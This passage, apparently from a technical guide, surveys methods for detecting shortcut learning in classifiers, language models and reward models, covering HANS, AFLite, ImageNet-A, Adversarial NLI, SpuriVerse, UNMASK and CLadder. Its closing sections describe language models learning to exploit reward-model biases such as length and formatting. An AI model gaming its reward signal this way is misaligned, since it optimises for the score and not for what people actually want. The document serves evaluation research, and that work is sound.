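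An edit can pass both checks and still change other things in the image. On the freight-car classifier, the method found a direction labelled "tracks", which the researchers present as a new shortcut. But the edits often recomposed the whole scene, and many left no car in the picture. The classifier labelled these empty tracks as freight cars, which is good evidence that it associates tracks with freight cars. It is weaker evidence that adding tracks to a picture of a passenger car would change the classifier's answer. An inpainting model that added tracks and left the car untouched could test that directly.

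## Building adversarial test sets

An adversarial test set consists of items that people write or select because models fail on them, or because a model that relies on a suspected shortcut would fail. ImageNet-D, for example, contains only images that four chosen models misclassified.

"Adversarial" more often refers to tiny changes to pixels. An attacker starts with an image $x$ and searches for another image $x'$ that the model misclassifies, with $\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ so small that people usually can't see the difference. The attacker computes the change for a particular network. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that most such changes fool only networks of the same family. The items in an adversarial test set, by contrast, are ordinary sentences and photographs, so a model could fail on similar inputs in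 use.

### Sentences that break a suspected rule

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This rule gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the words overlap just as much, but the hypothesis no longer follows.

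The rule works well in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 pairs. Among the pairs with this kind of overlap, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it, so its correlation strength is about 0.89. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the premise, and a model can handle those with another shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS around this rule and two special cases of it:

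| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| a run of consecutive words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete phrase or clause from the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

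Each of the three rules has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. A program filled each template in 1,000 ways, which makes 30,000 pairs. Every noun is a plausible subject or object of the verbs used with it, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd.

BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it was right on 95–99% of the pairs where the rules work and 4–16% of those where they fail. Its average of 55% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between HANS's two labels, so the shortcut is visible only when the two kinds of pair are scored separately. The templates also need separate scores because accuracy differs between them. BERT was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, but on 0%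 of those that only swap subject and object.

Crowdworkers correctly labelled 76% of a sample of HANS examples, and linguists 97%, so HANS is fairly hard for people too. But the crowdworkers did about equally well when the rules gave the right answer (75%) as when they gave the wrong one (77%), so the rules don't explain their errors.

A high score on HANS from a recent model would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use these rules. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data, BERT scored 100% on all parts of HANS. But when they left out the passive sentences whose hypothesis does follow, BERT got every one of those wrong. The passives left in its training data were all non-entailments, so it had probably learned a new shortcut. HANS itself may also be in recent models' training data, so a tester who wants to check for these rules should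 write new templates.

The designer of an adversarial test set has to suspect a shortcut rule before testing for it, although *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose candidate rules from the training texts.

### Filtering out the easy items

Filtering doesn't require anyone to name a shortcut. The best-known procedure, AFLite, was introduced with *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to. It has four steps:

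1. Train a strong model on a small part of the data, then discard that part. For WinoGrande, this took 6,000 of 53,000 items.
2. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers.
3. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the rest.
4. Remove the items whose labels the classifiers predict most reliably, and repeat from step 3 until few items qualify.

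The score in step 4 is

$$\tilde p(i)=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions for item } i}{\text{number of predictions for item } i}.$$

Suppose 50 classifiers predicted an item's label without having trained on it, and 45 were right. The item's score is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.75 it could be removed.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) presents AFLite's ability to remove items with previously unknown shortcuts as an advantage. However, AFLite's score measures only how easy an item is, and an item may be easy because it contains a shortcut or because the strong model extracted the core feature well. Low accuracy on the remaining items is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on shortcuts.

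ImageNet-A applies filtering to photographs and goes further by keeping only the hardest ones. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each picture. They removed a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they kept at most 15 pictures for each confusion, such as a Persian cat classified as a lynx. Finally, they picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the selection by hand left 80.

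The finished set has 7,500 images. The team estimates that people classify about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, scored about 2%, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal photographs of these classes. The images thus exposed weaknesses that the convolutional networks of 2019 shared. These figures are weak evidence about recent models, which have different architectures and far more training data.

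Some errors look like shortcuts, as when the networks associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Others don't. For example, a network labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel in different frames. A model's total score on ImageNet-A doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

### Writing items against a live model

For *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers wrote the hard items. Each worker received a passage and a label and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label, hoping the model would choose a different one. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. For example, one worker used a passage that contrasts melee weapons with ranged ones and wrote that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat. The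 model wrongly answered "entailment".

Two other people checked each item that fooled the model, and if they disagreed, a third decided. Only confirmed items went into the test sets. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and started another round.

| Round | Model the workers wrote against | Confirmed errors, share of all items written | Average attempts per passage | Test items |
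|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 2 | several RoBERTa models | 8.1% | 6.4 | 1,000 |
| 3 | several RoBERTa models with more training data | 8.6% | 6.4 | 1,200 |

The share of confirmed errors is a better measure of progress than accuracy on the finished test sets, because it also takes into account the items the model got right. The share rose slightly in round 3 only because the passages came from more varied sources. On Wikipedia passages like those in the earlier rounds, it fell to 6.9%.

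The team also trained models on the hypotheses alone, and these did poorly on the test sets. This check rules out a shortcut in earlier NLI datasets, where models can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Someone has to read the items to find out what the remaining errors have in common. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled all three development sets by the type of inference each item requires, so that testers can score each type separately.

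*Dynabench* (2021) describes an open web platform that does this for several tasks, with people writing items against leading models over repeated rounds.

### Small changes that alter the right answer

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes contrast sets, in which experts change existing test items slightly so that the right answer changes too. Exchanging "judge" and "actor" in the premise above is one such change. These edits keep the shortcut and change the right answer, the reverse of an image edit that replaces the background and keeps the bird. A model that relies on the shortcut therefore gives the same answer to the original and the edited item.

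It helps to count a pair as correct only if the model answers both versions correctly. With two labels, a model that relies entirely on the shortcut gets 50% of the individual items right but none of the pairs, while a model that guesses at random gets 50% of the items and 25% of the pairs right. A model that gets 80% of the items right could get from 60% to 80% of the pairs right, depending on how often its errors fall in the same pair.

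The experts can choose which items to change without using a model, so their choices need not put any particular model at a disadvantage. But they have to devise the changes themselves, and they tend to think of problems that researchers already study. Bowman and Dahl consider this tendency a reason not to use expert-written items for a general benchmark, though they accept such items for diagnosing particular failures (*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, 2021).

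### How selection against a model biases the scores

Bowman and Dahl's main target is selection by model error. They argue that it rewards models that are "different without being better". Suppose that model A misclassifies 200 of 1,000 items, and a test set consists of those 200. Model A scores 0%. Model B also misclassifies 200 of the 1,000, including 120 of A's errors, so it scores 40%. Model C misclassifies 250 but shares only 50 errors with A, so it scores 75% despite being the worst of the three on the full 1,000. In general, the score of a model $M$ on A's errors is

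$$\text{Acc}_{\text{selected}}(M)=1-\frac{\Pr(A\text{ and }M\text{ both wrong})}{\Pr(A\text{ wrong})},$$

which depends on the overlap between the two models' errors and not directly on how many errors $M$ makes. Selection can also remove whole skills from the test, because items that require a skill A has mastered never get in.

The results of Nie and colleagues contain an example. Here are two models trained on the same two older NLI datasets, with accuracy in percent (guessing gives 33%):

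| Model | MNLI | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

BERT scores 0% on round 1 by construction, because the round contains only examples that BERT got wrong. RoBERTa does better than BERT on MNLI but worse on rounds 2 and 3, which were written against RoBERTa models. The gap in round 2 could be due to chance, but the gap in round 3 is too large for that.

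Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on a larger scale in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite to filter the validation sets of four language datasets, with each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the strong model. They then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set. Stronger filtering models generally left harder items. After filtering with the strongest, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% on MNLI, whereas most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering.

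The ranking of the models depended on which model did the filtering. Part of this is noise, since the MNLI scores were all between about 35% and 45%, so close that a few items can change a model's rank. But almost every model fell, usually by several places, when its own pretrained version did the filtering, and none rose.

Filtering also selected items on which people disagree. The five annotators who labelled each MNLI item agreed less on the items that remained after filtering, particularly when the filtering used strong models. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If many are mislabelled, the better model could even score lower on the filtered set.

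One reply to the objection is to select items with several models. Nie and colleagues picked a RoBERTa at random for each attempt in rounds 2 and 3, so that writers wouldn't exploit the peculiarities of a single network. But these models differed only in their random seeds, and the table shows that RoBERTa was still at a disadvantage. Phang and colleagues suggest a more diverse group of filtering models, though this takes more resources and wouldn't remove the disputed items. A less demanding option is to record which model selected each item and score every model only on items that unrelated models selected.

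Fresh rounds also help because new items can't have been in a model's training data and a new source model exposes new errors. When Phang and colleagues tested models trained only on the older NLI datasets, only the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance on rounds 2 and 3, though all the models tested are now outdated. But scores from different rounds aren't comparable, since both the items and the source model change. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions that target each of several systems with its own items and compare how difficult it is to find valid ones that fool it.

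The most useful addition to an adversarial test set is an unselected control, a random sample from the same source as the selected items. Researchers can use it to estimate how often each model fails. They still need the selected items to see what the failures look like, because a random sample may contain only a few examples of a rare shortcut. The selected set alone can't show how rare that shortcut is.

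### SpuriVerse: from real errors to tested shortcuts

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) both selected examples that models got wrong and tested the suspected cause of the errors. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The training data for these models are too large for anyone to list the correlations in them, so the researchers started with errors and worked back to the shortcuts.

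GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. Yang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o whether a spurious correlation could explain each error and, if so, which features were responsible. This left 1,717 cases. The answers needed a careful check because the researchers had told GPT-4o in the prompt that the error was "most likely due to spurious correlation". Two team members reviewed the cases, corrected the suggested features where necessary, and accepted 194.

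The team then tested the suspected features. For example, if a person with an umbrella on a sunny day had led the model to answer "rainy", the team generated ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without. Stable Diffusion produced the 3,880 images for $310, and people checked that the images matched their descriptions. The team kept a pattern in the benchmark if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the feature. The 124 remaining patterns each have one real question, called the anchor, and ten generated images with the misleading feature, for a total of 1,364 questions.

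With only ten images on each side, a pattern can pass by luck. If a feature had no effect and a model was right on 70% of the images, its accuracy on the two sides would still differ by at least 30 points in the required direction about 11% of the time. With three models whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one shows such a difference is about 29%. At that rate, about 57 of 194 patterns with no effect would pass. In fact 124 patterns passed, which is more than luck would explain, but some of them may not be real.

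The largest category, at 37% of the patterns, is visual predominance, where the model answers based on the most eye-catching thing in the picture. Object co-occurrence accounts for 33%, for example when a model labels someone walking with ski poles as skiing. Some patterns don't fit the usual meaning of a shortcut. One category covers objects that look alike, and mistaking a mannequin for a person may be ordinary confusion.

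Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table shows percent accuracy for eight of them. The last column gives accuracy on 1,240 questions drawn at random from the source benchmarks.

| Model | Anchors | Generated images with the misleading feature | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.8 | 23.4 | 73.6 |
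| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models scored below chance on the anchors, and the highest score was 37.9%. They all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models.

GPT-4o's scores show how much selection matters. It ties for the lowest score on the anchors, which are its own errors, yet it has the third-highest score on the generated images and the second-highest on random questions. The other models' anchor scores are also lower than they would be on a fair sample of such scenes, because models tend to share errors. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between the anchors and the random questions to the misleading features, but the anchors would be harder than average even without them. Comparing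 freshly generated images with and without the feature is a fairer test of the cause, since the images used for selection can inflate the difference.

Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features and then answer without using them raised its accuracy on the anchors from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on random questions fell by only about two points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the anchors only to 25.0%.

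The team then fine-tuned two open models on about 70% of the patterns, used 10% for validation and tested on the rest, in five different splits. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen anchors | Qwen, unseen anchors | Llama, random questions | Qwen, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Random questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
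| Anchors | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with the misleading feature | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and random questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Training on the generated images raised accuracy on unseen patterns by about 40 points, but lowered it on random questions by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Each test split has only about 25 anchors, so a single anchor changes accuracy by about four points, but the gain on unseen patterns is much too large for that to matter.

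Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and that their ordinary accuracy had depended partly on shortcuts. But the models could instead have learned to avoid whichever answer the most obvious feature suggests, because that feature points to a wrong answer in every generated training image. This would help on the anchors and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding random questions to the training data reduced both the gain and the loss, as expected under either explanation. Training on the generated scenes both with and without the feature would help distinguish the two explanations, since avoiding the obvious answer would no longer always work. It still wouldn't show whether such repairs transfer to other kinds of shortcut, because the held-out patterns come from the same pipeline as the training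 patterns.

### CounterAnimal: natural photographs in unusual places

Selection bias also affects comparisons between kinds of model. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual test sets were built around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. On such test sets, CLIP models had seemed more robust to spurious features than classifiers trained on ImageNet.

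Wang and colleagues' test set, CounterAnimal, has photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in common surroundings and some in unusual but plausible ones, such as a polar bear on grass instead of snow. CLIP models of various sizes and with various training data did clearly worse in the unusual surroundings, though larger models and better training data reduced the drop. Wang and colleagues found only a limited effect on ImageNet classifiers.

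But this comparison may be biased in the opposite direction. *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), a reader's notes on the paper, describes the common group as pictures that CLIP models classify correctly and the unusual group as pictures they are likely to misclassify. If the surroundings were sorted into groups partly by CLIP's errors, the sorting itself would account for part of CLIP's larger drop. A fair comparison would need surroundings chosen without using either kind of model.

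The two groups also contain different photographs, so an animal may be smaller or better camouflaged in one than in the other. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that CLIP's accuracy gaps on CounterAnimal can't be due to backgrounds alone. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a more controlled alternative, with 33 classes of objects and animals that all appear on the same set of generated backgrounds.

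*SwordBench* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's common photographs for training and validation, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the dataset to plant a shortcut in natural photographs. The second paper's training sets pair two similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and show each in only one kind of setting, for instance one on snow and the other on grass. The test photographs show the animals in other settings. With this design, researchers know what the training data contained, at least for the final stage of training, but the test photographs can still differ in more than their background.

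## Testing language models and reward models

In text, a shortcut may be a particular word, the length of a passage, its formatting, the position of the answer, or the words that two passages share. Testers can break the link between such a feature and the right answer, as they do with images, but this is harder with text because the training data of large language models are usually unknown and an edit is more likely to change the right answer. For example, replacing "never" with "rarely" can mean that two sentences no longer contradict each other, whereas erasing a watermark from a photo of a bird doesn't change the bird.

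*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys the known shortcuts that models use when they learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Some are preferences the model has with any prompt, such as favouring the first or last option. Others come from the examples. If every example that mentions a city is labelled negative and every example that mentions a country is labelled positive, the model may label the next sentence about a city as negative. Because testers write the examples, they can set the strength of the correlation, as in a composed dataset.

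Length is one of the easiest shortcuts for a model to learn. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a language model to detect fake news in Urdu on a corpus whose fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In a second corpus, about half the articles are fake and both classes average 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles in this second corpus as fake. A model that treats long articles as fake would be expected to do this, but the two corpora also differ in topic and source. Comparing long and short versions of the same articles would better isolate the effect of length, if the shortening kept whatever shows that an article is fake.

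### UNMASK: from a correlation to a shortcut

Changing the length only tests a shortcut that somebody already suspects. *UNMASK* describes a procedure that also finds the suspects. Its main experiment is on MNLI, the inference dataset in which McCoy and colleagues had found the word-overlap shortcut, and it has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from 5,000 training pairs, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never".
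2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and a program removes near-duplicates. This reduced 625 candidates to 172.
3. A program runs every rule on the 5,000 pairs. It keeps a rule only if the pattern is linked to a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out 30%, then selects the ten best.
4. The researchers look at examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the usual one. A pattern stays in only if the model predicts the usual label too often on them.
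5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern and keep the right answer. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new text without seeing the intended label, and GPT-4o tries again if the two disagree.
6. The researchers compare the model's answers on the original and the edited text.

Step 3 measures a link by its odds ratio. In MNLI, 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the other pairs, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86. A rule needs at least 1.5. For step 6, let $x$ be the original text, $x'$ the edited one and $y_k$ the label that goes with the pattern. The effect of the edit is

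$$\Delta p=p_\theta(y_k\mid x')-p_\theta(y_k\mid x).$$

The pattern counts as a shortcut if $\Delta p$ averages below −0.03, a drop of three percentage points, and a paired test gives a p-value below 0.01.

In one original pair, the premise is that "all" temples of a certain style in Nepal are Hindu, and that both Hindu and Buddhist temples may be pagodas. The hypothesis is that neither kind may be a pagoda because "no one knows" the style. The edit removes "all" from the premise and changes the hypothesis so that temples "cannot" be pagodas because the style "is unknown". The premise and hypothesis still contradict each other, but they no longer contrast "all" with "no".

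The team trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI three times each. Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three runs. The table shows six of the ten:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT, in points | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | both |
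| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | neither |

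The fourth row is the best evidence that a correlation in the data need not be a shortcut for the model. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data and tested on the same 78 edited pairs, but RoBERTa's answers hardly changed. RoBERTa had passed step 4 for all ten patterns, so looking only at a model's errors, without editing the text, would have given the wrong answer for some of them.

The last row is weaker evidence, although it has the highest odds ratio. The drop for BERT is about as large as for negation words, but only 27 usable pairs remained after the checks. With 78 pairs and the same average and spread, the pattern would have passed, so it is better described as untested than as rejected.

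The researchers also ran the procedure on two sets of film reviews, where it found lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb" that were strongly linked to the label. They had enough examples to test 13 of these patterns on BERT, and none passed, with average changes of only 0.3 and 0.7 points. They had expected this, because reviewers use such words to express their opinion. An edit that keeps the opinion has to express it in other words, and any competent classifier should then give the same answer. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on particular words. Including an irrelevant feature that goes with the label but that the model ignores, such as a director's name, would have been a harder test of the procedure. The experiment used only one training run.

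Edits that change the right answer could account for part of the effects on MNLI. A reviewer read 50 accepted edits and found five where the meaning had become narrower or softer. If the right answer changed to "neutral" in 10% of the pairs, a perfect model would give the old label almost no probability in those pairs. Its average probability for the old label would then fall by nearly 10 points, which is as much as most of the drops in the table. The five cases were borderline, so the true share is probably smaller. Changed answers are also unlikely to explain the patterns that only BERT failed on, because they should have affected RoBERTa too.

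The nine confirmed patterns also amount to fewer than nine separate shortcuts, since three are versions of word overlap, five involve negative or absolute words, and one is length. When a text contains several patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them together, as in the Nepal edit, which removed four. The procedure then attributes the whole effect to each one. On a dataset of toxic comments, the researchers therefore added a stricter test that removes one pattern and keeps the others. For BERT, all ten patterns had passed when removed together, and nine passed the stricter test.

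A full run on MNLI cost less than $10 in model fees. However, the procedure can only find patterns that can be written in one line of code, which usually rules out detecting a model's reliance on tone or topic.

### Tests on part of the input

An easier check is to hide a part of the input that a model should need. If a classifier still does well, the rest of the input contains a cue.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) tests for shortcuts in a popular collection of real and fake news articles. A classifier that saw only the subject field, such as "worldnews", got every article right, because real and fake articles have no subject in common. The real articles all come from Reuters, whose name appears in 99.2% of them and in 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, but the F1 score (which combines the share of fake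 articles found with the share of articles flagged as fake that are fake) fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words lowered it only to 0.926. The cue is Reuters's general writing style, which no short list of edits can remove.

A partial-input test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model with the full input uses it. Most classifiers trained on this collection may never have received the subject field as input.

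For multiple-choice questions, the usual partial-input test shows the model the options without the question. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can succeed at this test for a harmless reason. Their example has the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. But it might also infer from the other three being hard to dispose of that the question is probably about recycling, and answer that question, which is more or less the original one.

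To separate the two, Balepur and colleagues have GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Their toolkit flags an item only if the models pick the right option by majority vote and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. They tried 23 models as judges of whether the questions match. The best, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut".

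This rule can still flag items because of lucky guesses. If an item with four options has no cue, each model has a 25% chance of picking the right one. The chance that at least two of three models do so is about 16% if they guess independently, and approaches 25% if they tend to guess the same option. When they do get the answer by luck, the guessed question will rarely match the real one, so the toolkit will flag most of these items. Balepur and colleagues report shortcuts in 21% of one benchmark, which is hard to interpret without the rate expected from guessing. Repeating the test with the options in several orders would help, though it wouldn't remove lucky guesses that don't depend on the order.

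Rewriting the answer options to remove a cue can create a different fault. Balepur and colleagues found implausible options and questions with more than one right answer in a harder version of the benchmark MMLU, for which a language model wrote extra wrong options. Models therefore score lower on this version partly because some of its questions are bad.

### Shortcut Suite and generated reasoning tasks

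*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, a collection of tests for several types of shortcut, for comparing models and prompting methods. Most of the tests are inference pairs like those in HANS, but some are sentiment or paraphrase items. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt did not reliably prevent shortcut use, and the researchers thought step-by-step reasoning might work better. These results are for models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may have been trained on the tests.

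Models may have seen the questions in any published test during training. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark on the open web. Procedural generation can reduce this risk, because a program can write new questions and compute their answers whenever a tester needs them, but a model can still learn patterns in the questions a program writes.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that a shortcut can answer many of the questions in CLadder, a widely used generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. CLadder picks a causal graph, probabilities and a question type, and turns them into a short story. Many of its questions give the chance of an outcome without a treatment and then with it, sometimes followed by five more probabilities, and ask whether the treatment would increase or decrease that chance.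 A model can get almost every one of these right by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease".

The simple comparison is sometimes valid, but a good test would include many questions where it fails. Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate from 80% to 85% in mild cases but lowers it from 50% to 30% in severe cases, and 70% of cases are severe. A model that compares only the recovery rates for mild cases will answer that the treatment helps, but the treatment lowers the overall recovery rate by 12.5 percentage points (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 20). Questions like this would make up CLadder's flip group.

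Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the text. The classifier was right 87% of the time, and 100% on one of the ten question types. Current reasoning models regularly score over 90%, so a program that can't reason about causes can match most of their accuracy.

The team then removed the background conditions and the causal graph, which are necessary for a formal solution, from the questions. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the team also removed the probabilities, so that nobody could calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. But on one question that GPT-5.2 had always answered correctly, deleting just "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero over 100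 attempts.

Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from copies of CLadder data in their training sets, but they can't confirm this because the training sets are secret. The results of the first deletion test could also be explained without such exposure, since a sensible person who read two recovery rates and no graph would probably assume the simplest graph and compare them. The scores on questions with missing numbers are harder to explain that way, though general knowledge of what usually causes what could help with some of the stories.

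Their last experiment tested frontier models on CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions. All the models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. The researchers take the low scores as a sign that the models' success on CLadder doesn't generalize. But the forest's score means that CounterBench has surface patterns of its own, and it is odd for several strong models to land so close to chance. It would be worth checking CounterBench's answers and prompts by hand before drawing conclusions about the models.

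Earlier checks had missed CLadder's patterns. One edit by its creators replaced the nouns with nonsense words but left the order of the numbers unchanged. Accuracy barely changed, which seemed to rule out surface cues. Clarke and colleagues recommend training a simple classifier on a generator's output as a minimum baseline, because this doesn't require guessing the right edit. They also suggest keeping the generator and its data private.

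### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. A shortcut in the reward model is worse than one in an ordinary classifier because training pushes the language model toward answers that exploit it.

Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. If $r(q,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $q$, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, as given in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), is

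$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid q)=\sigma\big(r(q,y_1)-r(q,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so testers measure how an edit changes that difference, called the margin. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer with plainer formatting, fewer words or a more neutral tone, and leaves the other answer unchanged. For example, the preferred answer might originally lead by 1.2, which gives a predicted preference of 77%. If it trails by 0.3 once its bullet points are removed, the predicted preference drops to 43%, and the reward model now scores the other answer higher.

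*DynaCF*'s formulas need care if reused in a test. They count every negative margin after the edit as a flipped preference, even when the reward model had already ranked the pair wrongly before the edit. They also give a pair a sensitivity of zero if no valid edit exists. That default may be reasonable for reducing shortcut learning, which is the method's purpose, but a tester who copied it would record untested pairs as robust.

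*RewardExplainer* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using a language model to add a suspected bias to the rejected answer while keeping its meaning and quality the same. This is closer to what happens in training, where a weak answer can win by gaining features that the reward model scores highly. The six suspected biases came from explanations for just 50 pairs scored by one reward model, so the list is probably incomplete.

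#### Length

The best-known shortcut in reward models is a preference for long answers. It starts as a weak correlation between length and human preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a large collection of answer comparisons, while random guessing would match 50%. Training a language model on the reward can greatly amplify this slight preference.

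The direction of a bias can vary between tasks. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer answers in mathematics. The search step of *UNMASK* found similar differences within RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. In one of its six parts, answers of more than 300 words are usually rejected. In the part on factual accuracy, answers with section headings are more often preferred. The researchers didn't test any reward model on these patterns, so they are only candidate shortcuts. A tester should still measure the effect of length separately for each kind of task, since opposite preferences could cancel out in an average.

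Length is also sometimes a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the error rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer. Shortening an answer may remove a step the reader needed, in which case a lower score is correct. Repeating a point in more words is a safer edit because it adds only length, though people may reasonably dislike the repetition.

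The same paper also argues that reducing the preference for length can shift training pressure to other biases, most likely agreement with the user and a confident tone. Testing only for length afterwards would make the fix look successful even if those biases had grown.

#### Agreement with the user

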